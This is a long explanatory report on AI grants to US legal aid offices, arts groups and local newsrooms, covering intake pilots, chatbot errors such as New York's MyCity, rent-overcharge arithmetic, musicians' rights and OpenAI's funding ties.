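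The records contain diagnoses, Social Security numbers and details of who needs help getting dressed. Colorado told case managers in 2023 not to put a client's name, date of birth or Social Security number in an unencrypted email. Pasting a case file into a personal chatbot account would expose far more. Federal health privacy law generally requires a health organisation to have a written agreement with a software supplier before the supplier handles identifiable patient records, and schools must also follow the rules on student records. San Juan County, in Community Connections' territory, has about 700 residents, so even with names removed, a neighbour could recognise someone from a diagnosis and an age.

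## Legal aid and housing: Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance and JustFix

Tenants can fight an eviction in court, and people who lose food stamps by mistake can appeal, but in most places neither group has a right to a free lawyer, because the constitutional right to one applies to criminal cases. Civil legal aid offices fill part of this gap by giving people on low incomes free help with housing, benefits, domestic violence, guardianship and other civil matters. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance (GBLA) is one such office, in Kern County, California. JustFix builds online tools for renters in New York.

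Pemberton writes in *Everlaw, LSNTAP and OpenAI Partner to Bring AI Training to Legal Aid* that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92% of their legal problems. The figure comes from a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of legal aid. It includes problems that nobody took to a lawyer, so it doesn't measure how many callers legal aid offices turn away.

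Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance (GBLA) receives 500 to 700 calls a week, and its caseload grew by 41% between 2022 and 2025, according to KERO's *Kern County faces attorney shortage*. GBLA's 2024 annual report counted 2,278 cases that year, or about one for every 14 calls at 600 calls a week. Some people call more than once or need something other than a lawyer, so the office turns away fewer than 13 in 14 callers, but it clearly can't take most of them. Kern County has about 0.9 lawyers for every 1,000 residents, compared with 4.4 in California as a whole.

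### From the first call to a lawyer

Suppose a farmworker in Delano, north of Bakersfield, gets a legal paper from her landlord. She calls GBLA's main intake line, where an employee takes her details and checks whether she is eligible, according to South Kern Sol. Most of the office's programmes have an income limit. The employee must also check for conflicts of interest, because GBLA can't help her against a landlord who is already its client.

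Then someone has to work out what the paper is. If it is a three-day notice to pay the rent or leave, the landlord hasn't sued yet. If it is a court summons, the tenant generally has ten court days to respond, and if she misses the deadline, the landlord can win without a trial. A caller who doesn't read English well may describe both papers the same way.

GBLA's funders set further eligibility conditions. One of its eviction projects is for tenants whose landlords have lawyers, and its senior programme serves people aged 60 and over. A newer eviction programme is for residents of the city of Bakersfield, so the caller in Delano couldn't use it.

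After intake, a client might get advice over the phone, a limited service such as a letter, full representation in court, or a referral elsewhere. GBLA classed 28% of its 2024 work as advice, 31% as brief service and 41% as extended service. Housing made up 55% of the cases it closed.

GBLA can sometimes resolve a housing dispute just by writing to the landlord. In April 2024, a 70-year-old tenant received a 90-day notice to leave after reporting a rodent infestation to code inspectors. GBLA sent the landlord two letters, and nine days after the notice, the landlord's lawyer cancelled it. Referrals can take much longer. Two clients who asked for help with a guardianship that month met the income limit but didn't fit any funded programme, and they waited until October for a volunteer lawyer.

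### The pilot in Bakersfield

The OpenAI Foundation describes GBLA's project in half a sentence, as a pilot of AI tools "to support intake and multilingual resources". It doesn't name the tools or say whether callers talk to them directly or only employees use them. It also doesn't give any results or explain who checks the output.

GBLA's 2024 report lists eight people who work on eligibility. If they split 600 calls a week equally, each would take 75, or about one every half hour. Software that wrote up each call and filled in the case record could save them some of that time.

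Kassie Mullican, the office's director of community development, told KERO that GBLA lacked capacity, funding and attorneys. Faster intake alone would not add attorneys, so it would mostly mean that more callers get through and more are turned away. That would still help, because a tenant with ten days to answer a summons is better off being turned away on the first day than on the ninth.

The multilingual material could help people before they need a lawyer. One of GBLA's clients, a single mother who spoke only Spanish, used to get help from her property manager with her subsidised housing forms. A new manager refused, and she didn't fully understand what the forms required. She missed her recertification and fell behind on the rent, and the landlord sued. GBLA negotiated a settlement that let her stay, but a clear explanation in Spanish might have prevented part of the trouble.

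About 12% of GBLA's clients in 2024 spoke mainly Spanish, and another 2% spoke Punjabi, Arabic or other languages. Most of its programme staff are multilingual, so the office can probably check a Spanish leaflet itself, but it may need an outside reader for one in Punjabi.

### How far other offices have got

The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a 2025 grantee of the Fund according to The IE Voice, has a similar problem on a similar scale. Its housing hotline gets more than 25,000 calls a year, according to LAJTC, a California network for legal aid technology. The Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that many callers wait a long time or never get through. Students at the lab built the society a prototype that conducts housing intake. They planned to try it on sample data, then have staff test its accuracy and safety before running a small pilot with real callers.

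In 2026 another group of Stanford students worked on a telephone system for a housing hotline that is open only part of the week. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2026), the system would check for eligibility and conflicts of interest, ask more than 100 questions in English or Spanish, and enter the answers in the case record during the call. It was one of five projects with three legal aid groups. The lab wrote that none of the tools was ready for wide release by the summer.

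One wrong answer among those hundred can do a lot of damage. If the system records a summons as a notice, the caller may go to the back of the queue and miss her deadline. An employee who reads the record later may not catch the error, because the rest looks complete. Offices can guard against this by having the system ask for a photo of the paper and send every possible summons to a person immediately.

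There is less research on whether AI improves legal aid work than the number of projects suggests. The best-known field study dates from 2024, which is old for this technology. Colleen Chien of the University of California, Berkeley, and the lawyer Miriam Kim surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and followed 91 of them through a trial of AI tools. After a month, 90% reported higher productivity, according to Law360, but only a quarter reported a medium or high increase. The participants were judging their own productivity. The study is decent evidence that legal aid staff found the tools useful, but the 90% figure doesn't show whether they served more clients or gave better advice.

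### What a rent history shows

JustFix grew out of days its founders spent in New York's housing court, watching tenants arrive without lawyers, carrying bags of loose papers and searching their phones for photos (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). Its first app helped tenants, mainly those in rent-regulated apartments, build a case about poor conditions, according to Business Insider's *There's finally an app that helps tenants deal with terrible landlords*. The AI tools it is now exploring would help renters with rent records and eviction, which are harder subjects.

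About a million apartments in New York City are rent-stabilised. A public board sets the most landlords can add to the rent at each renewal, and landlords must register the rent with the state every year. A tenant can get the apartment's rent history from the state for free. For each year, it usually lists the tenant, the dates of the lease and the legal rent, which is the maximum the landlord could charge. If the landlord charged less, the history should also list that lower amount, called the preferential rent.

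The difference matters because of a 2019 change in state law. With narrow exceptions, a landlord who gives a tenant a preferential rent must base renewal increases on that rent for as long as the tenant stays. When the tenant leaves, the landlord can generally charge the next one the full legal rent.

A tenant can look for an overcharge by comparing each increase with the board's limit for that year. Missing years, a large jump between tenants or a sudden change from "stabilised" to "exempt" are also reasons to ask questions. None of these proves that the landlord broke the law, since some improvements to an apartment justify a higher rent. The record contains only what landlords reported, so the tenant should compare it with her own leases and receipts.

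In an example with invented figures, Ana moved into a rent-stabilised apartment in 2024 and renewed her lease for a year in 2025, when the limit on rent increases was 3%.

| Year | Tenant | Legal rent | Rent charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Previous tenant | $2,400 | $1,500 |
| 2024 | Ana | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| 2025 | Ana | $2,472 | $2,100 |

Ana's monthly rent in 2025 should have been at most $1,854 ($1,800 × 1.03). The landlord charged $246 a month more, or $2,952 over the year. If the overcharge was wilful, she could recover three times that amount, $8,856.

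Suppose a language model applies the 3% to the legal rent. This gives a maximum of $2,472, so the model's output is that Ana's $2,100 rent is lawful, and she drops a good claim. If she later falls behind on rent and the landlord sues, she may also go to court without knowing about one of her best defences.

The model could also make the opposite mistake. It could compare Ana's first rent with the previous tenant's, find a 20% increase and tell her that the landlord overcharged her from the start. But Ana was a new tenant in 2024, and the landlord could have charged her up to $2,400. If she withheld the supposed overcharge that year, she would owe the money and could face eviction.

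In both cases the model would have copied the figures and done the sums correctly, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error. Someone has to check which rule the model applied. The Foundation says renters, organisers and legal aid partners are shaping JustFix's work, and the legal aid partners are the obvious people to check the rule.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. When reporters tested it in 2024, it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). City law forbids this. A tenant turned away because of that answer would never have seen it, so they could not have corrected it.

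The city kept the chatbot running and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024). In March 2025, it extended the chatbot to questions about city services in general.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the problems had continued. When auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It couldn't help with a clumsily worded question about summer camps for a five-year-old until the auditors reordered the words. They noted that such failures could most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English, who are also among those most likely to need legal aid.

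The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors said the office had left some questions out of the calculation, and that including them gave an accuracy range of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August users asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the city preferred about 2%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating and users who believe a false answer have no reason to complain.

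In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

### Chatbots run by legal aid groups

Legal aid groups have since launched public chatbots with narrower subjects and closer supervision. Some also build tools for employees. Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas, for example, has worked on one chatbot for the public and another that answers administrative questions from its staff.

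In New York, the tenants' group Housing Court Answers launched Roxanne in January 2025. It helps renters document repair problems, write to their landlords and complain to the city, according to LawNext's *AI-Powered Tool Launches to Help New York Tenants Enforce Their Repair Rights* (2025). One of its developers told Law360 that they considered covering eviction and rent but decided against it because a mistake could get somebody evicted (*NYU Law Professor On His AI-Powered Tenants' Rights Bot*). JustFix has chosen those two subjects. Models have improved since Roxanne's developers made that decision, but a wrong answer about eviction would harm a tenant just as much.

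Legal Aid of North Carolina lets its chatbot, LIA, answer questions about eviction. The organisation has fewer than 200 lawyers, and its hotline at one point received over 300,000 calls a year. LIA uses retrieval and has switched between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Volunteer lawyers from the firm K&L Gates write test questions and check LIA's answers against the source material, according to *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI* (Poggio, 2026). This should catch errors that many users would run into, but it can't catch every error in a live conversation because no lawyer reads the answer before the user does.

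In February 2026, Bay Area Legal Services in Florida launched Bailey B., an AI chatbot that answers tenants' questions and drafts a few basic court documents. The group hopes it will eventually draft as many as 40. Bailey B. is meant for people who earn too much for free legal aid but can't afford a lawyer, according to WUSF's *This AI chatbot helps renters know their rights* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Legal Nonprofit Launches AI Tool To Bridge Justice Gap* reported that before the launch, housing lawyers tried to trick it into making mistakes and the group's clients tried it out.

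### Who may give legal advice

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and practising without a licence can be a crime in both California and New York. Anyone may publish general legal information, as opposed to legal advice, which applies the law to one person's situation and recommends what to do. For example, a web page can explain that a New York landlord must demand overdue rent in writing at least 14 days before suing. Telling a tenant that her notice gave her only ten days and that she should ask the judge to dismiss the case is legal advice.

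These rules cause little trouble for software that only employees use. If the software drafts a letter or suggests that a caller has a defence, a lawyer can correct the draft and take responsibility for the advice, as with a paralegal's work.

People use a public chatbot without a lawyer in between, and they tend to describe their own problem and ask what to do. Kezia Hill, who oversees Bailey B., says its conversations are not legal advice. But a chatbot that drafts a court motion from a tenant's facts does something close to a lawyer's job, and a disclaimer may not protect its operator if a regulator looks at what the service does. JustFix would face the same question. It would be giving information if it explained the columns of a rent history, but telling Ana that her landlord owes her $2,952 is much more like advice.

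The restrictions protect people from bad advice but leave many with none. California is considering a partial exception. In June 2026 its Supreme Court asked for public comment on a rule that would let trained "community justice workers" give limited legal advice under the supervision of legal aid lawyers, according to the Legal Aid Association of California's *California Supreme Court Opens Public Comment on Community Justice Worker Proposal* (2026). The legal aid organisation would be professionally responsible for their work. Comments closed in August, and the court had not approved the rule when KERO reported on it in September.

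The proposal applies to people, not chatbots, but it could change how GBLA uses AI. The office already employs non-lawyers to represent clients in Social Security cases, which federal rules allow. Under the proposed rule, it could also train intake workers, supervised by a lawyer, to use AI to find the relevant law and advise the tenant in Delano about her summons.

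## Arts and culture: Nashville Jazz Workshop, the August Wilson Center and the Library Foundation of Los Angeles

People are unlikely to lose a home or health care because an arts group's AI tool gave a wrong answer. Many artists object to AI mainly because companies trained models on their work without permission and now sell products that compete with them. How far this objection applies to the Fund's arts grantees depends on how they use AI. The Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to use it on concert recordings, the August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pittsburgh wants help with office work, and the Library Foundation of Los Angeles supports free public access to AI tools.

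### Making a concert archive searchable

The Nashville Jazz Workshop teaches jazz and puts on concerts in a small venue called the Jazz Cave. Audiences averaged 60 to 70 people in the year to June 2024, according to Impala's *Nashville Jazz Workshop*, a profile based on a tax filing, so recordings could reach far more people than the concerts do. The workshop already has some performances on film, including the pianist Beegie Adair playing "Autumn Leaves". The OpenAI Foundation doesn't say how large the archive is or how the search would work, but a project like this normally has four steps.

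The first is digitising. Recent concerts are probably digital files already, but someone has to play each old tape from start to finish, so a two-hour concert takes at least two hours to copy. The GRAMMY Museum (2025) awarded $20,000 to a project digitising nearly 800 tapes of early electronic music, or about $25 a tape. A damaged tape or a badly adjusted machine can spoil the copy and everything that depends on it.

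Speech recognition software then transcribes the talk between tunes, when a bandleader often names the players and tells the story behind a song. The software is least accurate with unusual names spoken over applause, and when there is only music or clapping, it sometimes produces words that nobody said.

Next, the Workshop would tag each track with the tune and the players. Even people spell names inconsistently. BroadwayWorld's *Jaimee Paul Releases Live Album at Nashville Jazz Workshop* spells one trumpeter's first name both "Lief" and "Leif", and a simple search for one spelling would miss tracks tagged with the other. Tunes are hard to identify from the sound because soloists depart from the melody and many jazz tunes share the same chords. "Ornithology", which Charlie Parker made famous, uses the chords of "How High the Moon", so software that matches harmony could confuse the two.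 Old programmes and set lists are better evidence where they survive. If the archive had 5,000 tracks and the software tagged 95% of them correctly, nobody would know which 250 were wrong.

The last step is search by meaning. A basic keyword search for "sad trumpet ballad" would miss a track described as a "slow, mournful horn solo". A model instead converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the search phrase the same way, and the software returns the tracks whose embeddings are closest to that of the phrase.

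Suppose there were only two numbers, one for sadness and one for how prominent the trumpet is. The search phrase might be (0.9, 0.8), the mournful solo (0.8, 0.9) and a cheerful trumpet tune (0.1, 0.9). The mournful solo is much closer to the phrase, so it comes first. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning. Some track is always the closest, so a search can return a poor match when the archive has no good one. Searches that exclude something can also fail. "Ballads without a singer" may return tracks with singers, because the phrase is still partly about singers.

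The listening companion could build on this archive. A newcomer listening to "My Funny Valentine" might ask why the trumpeter has stopped playing the tune, and learn that he is improvising over its chords. But if the companion works only from text, it may describe a typical performance of the song and point out a piano solo that isn't on this recording, and a newcomer might not notice. Nashville Jazz Workshop runs classes for non-players as well as players, according to its *Who We Are*, so its teachers would be good people to test the companion.

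### The rights of the musicians

A concert recording usually involves at least two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. US law also generally forbids recording a live performance without the performers' consent. A musician who let the Workshop record a concert for its archive has not necessarily agreed to let it put the music online or let an AI company train on it. A searchable list of dates, players and tunes should raise few legal problems. Letting the public hear the recordings would probably require more permissions, some from the heirs of musicians who have died.

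The recordings can also be worth money. In October 2026 the label Green Hill Music released an album that the singer Jaimee Paul had recorded at the Workshop in April. BroadwayWorld reports that it is the first in a series that will include albums by Dara Tucker and Lori Mechem, a founder of the Workshop. A musician who hopes to sell a live album may not want the same concert to be free online.

The Workshop paid local musicians $175,762 in its 2026 financial year, according to Nashville Jazz Workshop's *Rooted & Growing*. It depends on these musicians, so it has a strong reason to get their consent first. It could ask separately about archiving, streaming and AI training, and choose a software supplier that agrees not to train on the files.

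### Office work at the August Wilson Center

The August Wilson Center, named after the playwright, presents art and performance from African American culture and the wider African diaspora. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't say which administrative tasks the center wants to use AI for, but many arts applicants wanted help with donor outreach, understanding their audiences and back-office work. At an arts center, this could mean drafting a grant report, scheduling rehearsal rooms or identifying ticket buyers who haven't returned.

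This kind of use is likely to draw fewer objections because the system neither takes in artists' work nor produces art. For example, a language model could, without taking bookings away from performers, draft the centre's report on the $100,000 that the Ford Foundation (2025) gave it for general operations.

Some artists would still object, since the model may have learned to write partly from books and plays that its developer never licensed. Administrative use can also extend into creative work. For example, an AI-generated poster may replace a paid designer. The centre could avoid most of these problems by allowing staff to use AI for schedules, reports and spreadsheets but not for images or scripts.

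### Free AI at the Los Angeles Public Library

The Library Foundation of Los Angeles raises money for the Los Angeles Public Library, which has a Central Library and 72 branches. The OpenAI Foundation credits it with helping the library provide "free access to emerging AI technologies", but doesn't name the tools or explain whether access means paid accounts, computers or classes. *The Library We Share* (2026), the library's five-year plan, commits the library to more digital literacy teaching at all its locations but doesn't mention AI. More than 19,000 people answered a survey for the plan. The additions they most often asked for included makerspaces, unusual items to borrow, and studios for music, film and podcasts.

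The library's class listings are better evidence of what patrons learn. Some early classes were close to product tutorials. In February 2025, Los Angeles Public Library's *AI for Small Business Success* included instructions for opening a ChatGPT account. The day before, a marketing firm's founder gave a talk on using ChatGPT to write "keyword-rich content" for websites, according to Los Angeles Public Library's *Automate Your SEO Using AI*.

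The 2026 classes focused more on risks. In February, the Los Angeles Public Library's *AI Essentials Workshop* taught seniors and other adults to write prompts for ChatGPT or Gemini and to protect their privacy. The Library Foundation funded it through a programme for teenagers, months before the OpenAI grant. In April, a teenage volunteer taught adults to recognise scams and deepfakes in the library's *AI Literacy Workshop*, and the Robertson branch offered a similar class in August. In May, *AI Essentials*, an afternoon event at the Central Library, covered AI in the arts and how to keep personal information out of AI models. One of the two speakers runs a company that sells AI software, and the other built an AI team at Amazon's advertising business.

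These listings name only two chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini. LA County Library, a separate system, took a more useful approach in September 2026 with *AI for Everyday Life*, a class that compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Patrons who put the same question to several chatbots can see that the answers differ. The Fund is product-agnostic, so the Library Foundation could pay for classes like this. It could also pay for an openly available model that runs on the library's own computers, so that patrons' questions never reach an AI company.

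AI companies are more directly involved in some other cities and states. San José residents can take a "ChatGPT Fundamentals" course through a programme with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Bay Area Council's *AI for All*. Georgia library cardholders get free access to Google's AI courses, according to Google's *We’re partnering with the Georgia Public Library Service* (2026). A company that teaches beginners with its own product may gain customers, and it has little reason to dwell on when they shouldn't use it. New York's three public library systems accepted money for AI training from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. In Queens Public Library's *Google grant announcement*, their presidents said they wanted New Yorkers to understand "both the promise and the perils" of AI.

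Librarians disagree about how much to use AI. *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (Computers in Libraries, 2026) compared 16 library systems and found that most favoured "responsible innovation" but differed widely in how much risk they would accept. Signal Cleveland reported that an employee of the Cuyahoga County library in Ohio had criticised the library for spending taxpayers' money on AI.

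The Los Angeles school district has blocked most generative AI on students' school devices and accounts for the 2026–27 school year, according to bzh.life's *Школярам Лос-Анджелеса заблокували ШІ на навчальних пристроях*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. The block doesn't cover personal devices or accounts, so a student could still use a chatbot at the library after school. Library staff would then have to decide how to help with homework. They do have experience with basic technology support. Library Foundation of Los Angeles' *Impact Report* reports that 24,903 patrons received digital help at their local branches in 2024–25.

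### Why arts groups want the money

Arts grants are often small and tied to one event. In 2023 the Nashville Jazz Workshop received $7,000 for two concerts and a class by the saxophonist Kirk Whalum, according to South Arts' *Nashville Jazz Workshop* (2023). Under the Fund's 10% guideline, even an organisation with the minimum budget could receive up to $50,000, which is seven times as much and would not be tied to an event. A grant of that size would equal 28% of what the Workshop paid local musicians in its 2026 financial year. San Diego's library charity received $100,000 in the Fund's first round, according to Library Foundation SD (2025).

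Federal money has also become less reliable. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled grants to arts and cultural organisations across the country, telling them by letter that their projects no longer fitted federal priorities. Mother Jones (2026) describes how Angela Sutton and a team of archaeologists in Nashville had to stop partway through excavating a forgotten Black neighbourhood.

Federal courts later ruled against the government in two cases. One ruling ordered the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work such as historical research, to reverse its mass cancellations. The other struck down restrictions on "gender ideology" at the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA). Some NEH funding resumed, but Mother Jones reports that the administration had appealed both rulings and that no past NEA funding had been restored, so arts groups that lost NEA grants may still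 have gaps in their budgets.

The Library Foundation of Los Angeles lists the NEA as giving between $50,000 and $99,999 in the year to June 2025. This doesn't mean it lost a grant, and the other two organisations may have had their own reasons to apply. But the cuts make a large unrestricted grant harder for any arts group to turn down, even one with doubts about AI.

### Why many artists object

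Much of the anger is about training. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on images collected from the web, mostly without asking the artists. AI companies argue that this kind of training is fair use under US copyright law. Many artists reply that even if it is legal, a company shouldn't use their work to build a cheaper substitute for them. Illustrators worry about losing work on posters and book covers, and musicians about losing work on background music for adverts and films, jobs that often support the work they care about more.

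Critics also say that AI projects at museums and other arts institutions do more for technology firms than for artists, because the firms get a respected setting and a new audience for their products while the artists get little pay or control. OpenAI, the company, has faced this charge. In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, its video generator, briefly opened it to the public in protest, accusing the company of using their unpaid work for publicity.

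Some institutions have gone ahead despite protests. After an open letter called for an end to a museum exhibition that used Stable Diffusion, its curator, Prindle, told Magyar Nemzet that the letter was important feedback but not enough reason to close the show. The exhibition drew on two historical collections and one of contemporary art. The museum had tried to contact the contemporary artists' estates and the one artist still alive, and got permission where the law required it. Many of the older works were in the public domain. The museum also said its images would not become part of Stable Diffusion's training data.

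This is a good answer to the complaint that the museum was handing over its own collection. But it doesn't address the rights of artists whose images Stable Diffusion had already been trained on, which a museum can't fix by getting permission for its own pictures. The Nashville Jazz Workshop would have the same problem if it got every player's consent and then used a model trained on other musicians' unlicensed recordings.

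The Illinois Philharmonic Orchestra, which received $40,000 in the Fund's first round, sees no conflict between championing live music and trying AI, according to H-F Chronicle's *Illinois Philharmonic Orchestra awarded $40K Grant from OpenAI Foundation’s People-First AI Fund*. An unrestricted grant makes this position easier to defend, but groups that want nothing to do with AI had little chance of getting one.

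They may have a better chance of funding from Humanity AI (2026), an initiative that opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in September. The call includes work that challenges harmful AI, and the initiative's goals for the arts include protecting artists' work. It also prioritises open models over closed ones where a project depends on AI. However, the $10 million is a fifth of the Fund's 2026 round, and arts groups must compete for it with education and labour projects.

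The three organisations and the artists they work with do not appear to have reacted publicly so far to the October 2026 grants. That may change in Nashville, where musicians could find that their own performances are going into an AI system.

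## Local news: Honolulu Civil Beat, the Colorado News Collaborative and the American Journalism Project

In 2026, 238 US counties had no professional news source of their own, 12% more than a year earlier. People there can still follow Congress online, but often no reporter attends the county budget meeting. The count comes from Northwestern University, which also found that more than two newspapers closed for every outlet that opened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism*.

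The $600 million comes from Press Forward, a coalition that 22 funders started in 2023 and that now has 144. It finished investing the money about two years ahead of schedule. The Fund's whole 2026 round is a twelfth of that sum and also covers community services and the arts. The Foundation has not published how the money is split among the three areas. Dale Anglin, who runs Press Forward, told the Associated Press that "you can't nonprofit your way out of this problem," and she expects some outlets to close whatever donors do.

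### From a hearing to a story in Hawaii

Hawaii's legislators introduce more than 3,000 bills in a session of about four months, and they have exempted themselves from the state's open-meetings law. In September 2025, the nonprofit newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat launched Digital Democracy Hawaiʻi, a public website that aims to make the legislature easier to follow. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, developed the original version in 2023 with a university and a web company, and the Knight Foundation and Arnold Ventures paid to bring it to other states. The tool is older than Civil Beat's grant from the Fund.

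Both chambers post recordings of their hearings and floor sessions within 24 hours, according to Digital Democracy's *Data sources*. A transcription service uses AI to turn the speech into text within a few hours, and facial recognition software helps identify the speakers. The project then cuts the video into segments, one for each bill under discussion, and indexes them so that a search for a name or phrase leads to the relevant minute of a hearing.

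A raw transcript would be risky to quote because speech recognition often gets 10% or 20% of words wrong. Even at 10%, a two-minute answer of 300 words would contain about 30 mistakes. Contractors correct every transcript and confirm who is speaking, which takes at least two hours for each hour of video. The site launched with more than 890 hours of video, which would take at least 1,780 hours to edit, most of a year's work for one full-time employee. Both the software and the editors still have trouble with Hawaiian names, with their diacritical marks.

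The site also gathers bills, votes, campaign donations and gifts from government records. The records have no common identification number, so the John Kealoha who testified in 2024 may not be the one who testified in 2025. AI helps to match the names and people review the matches, but Digital Democracy warns that the database will always be imprecise. According to CalMatters (2025), an engineer found before the launch that a third of the entries in the state's own campaign finance data were duplicates, which the state commission then fixed. If the duplicates were of average size, they would have inflated the donation total by 50%.

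A reader who searches for "gambling" gets links to the moments when legislators discussed it, and can then look up the related bills. But the search misses Senate Bill 893, a proposal for casinos on Oʻahu that got further than any other gambling measure in 2025. It began as an almost empty bill titled "Relating to the Economy". Civil Beat's *Who Is Your Lawmaker Listening To?* (2025) warned readers about this gap at the launch.

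In an early story, Civil Beat reporters Blair and Leonard (2025) found that legislators had voted yes 98% of the time in the 2025 session, and asked people at the Capitol why. Colin Moore, a political scientist, said that bills on which members disagree die before they reach a vote. Senator Jarrett Keohokalole attributed the figure to consensus and to members' deference to committee chairs. Lauren Matsumoto, the House minority leader, pointed out that a member who sits silently during a floor vote is counted as a yes. The reporters couldn't have learned from the vote data that the 98% includes silence as well as support.

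AI contributed little to that finding, since an ordinary database can count votes. It was more useful for the transcripts, because few newsrooms could pay someone to type up 890 hours of hearings. Blair and Leonard used the recorded debates to show how senators argued over an assault weapons bill before shelving it by a single vote. Civil Beat has also used the data to examine whose bills pass and which legislators speak.

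In California, CalMatters also uses AI to look for unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest and to send reporters "tip sheets" about them. CalMatters reporter Ryan Sabalow showed trainee journalists how the database connects votes to donations. In his example, a wildfire liability bill died in a committee whose members had received millions of dollars from unions that opposed it, according to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026). A reporter still has to find out whether the money changed anyone's vote, since unions often give to politicians who already agree with them. Civil Beat's descriptions of the Hawaii site don't mention tip sheets.

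### Colorado's AI learning network

Civil Beat can spend its grant on its own reporting. The OpenAI Foundation also funded organisations that can extend the benefits to other outlets. One is the Colorado News Collaborative (COLab), which connects 200 local news organisations and is coordinating a statewide AI learning network. COLab's *Better News for all Coloradans* gives an older figure of more than 100 outlets.

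The Foundation doesn't say what the network will teach or whether COLab will pass on any cash. Shared training seems the better use of the money. If COLab received a hypothetical $500,000 and split it equally, each of the 200 organisations would get $2,500. The full $500,000 could pay a small team to train all of them for a year or two.

COLab has already published useful columns on AI. One in 2024 described how Colorado newsrooms were using it, and another in 2025 reproduced the Denver Post's AI policy, which is only five bullet points long. A weekly paper with three employees could adapt that policy in an afternoon. Newsrooms in a network could also warn each other about failures. If a transcription tool mixed up two council members in one town, the other newsrooms could check their own transcripts before printing a misattributed quote.

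### Who chooses the newsrooms

The American Journalism Project gives grants and advice to more than 50 nonprofit newsrooms, which together reach over 100 communities in 38 states. The Foundation's board chooses which organisations like this receive money from the Fund to regrant, and each organisation then chooses the newsrooms within the Foundation's terms.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the Project, unlike the Foundation, already knows which of its newsrooms have a capable editor and which are about to run out of cash. Another is that a reporter's grant comes from the Project rather than directly from OpenAI's owner. But a newsroom outside the Project's portfolio probably has little chance of getting any of this money, and for-profit local papers have none, even though many of the counties that lost their news lost a for-profit paper.

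OpenAI, the company, funded the Project before the Foundation did. In 2023 the company gave it $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, which helped the Project start its Product & AI Studio. In July 2026, less than three months before the Fund's announcement, the company promised another $5 million over two years and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

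Under the 2023 deal, the American Journalism Project, not OpenAI, distributed the grants to newsrooms. The Project expected to choose about ten newsrooms, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*, but the number grew to 31 according to Axios, or 29 according to the Project. In December 2024 the Project announced $1.4 million for 27 newsrooms, an average of about $52,000 each. If it divides the Foundation's money into grants of similar size, a typical newsroom would get much less than the Fund's average direct grant of about $307,000.

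The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) describes what newsrooms did with the help. The Centro de Periodismo Investigativo in Puerto Rico developed prompts for translating its articles and had an editor review the results. Enlace Latino NC used the same approach to produce its first newsletter in English, and Boyle Heights Beat used it to publish urgent information in more than one language during the Los Angeles fires. Wisconsin Watch used software to search podcasts and radio shows for claims worth checking, and estimated that each fact check took a sixth of the time.

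The translations are the most convincing example, because three newsrooms found the method useful and one relied on it in an emergency. The figures are harder to interpret. Four newsrooms that used AI in their year-end fundraising saw donations rise by 30%, but they also had help from a consultancy, and the Project doesn't compare them with newsrooms that didn't use AI. It also reports that participants' confidence with AI rose by about 30%, but that doesn't show that their journalism improved.

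### Cash and credits

The Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, has also received money from both the Foundation and the company. Lenfest will use the Foundation's board-directed grant to train local reporters, working with Axios and other partners and focusing on underserved communities.

The company supports a separate Lenfest programme that places full-time AI engineers in newsrooms for two years. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each gave the programme $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits. In September 2026 OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits, without Microsoft (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Lenfest says it won't fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing.

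| Date | Giver | Recipient | Cash | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI (the company) | American Journalism Project | $5 million | up to $5 million |
| 2024 | OpenAI (the company) | Lenfest Institute | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Lenfest Institute | unpublished share of $9.5 million | none announced |
| July 2026 | OpenAI (the company) | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $3 million |
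| September 2026 | OpenAI (the company) | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million |
| October 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Civil Beat, COLab and the American Journalism Project | unpublished shares of $50 million | none |

The company's four gifts total $17.5 million in cash and up to $15.5 million in credits, so nearly half of their stated value is credit for OpenAI's own products.

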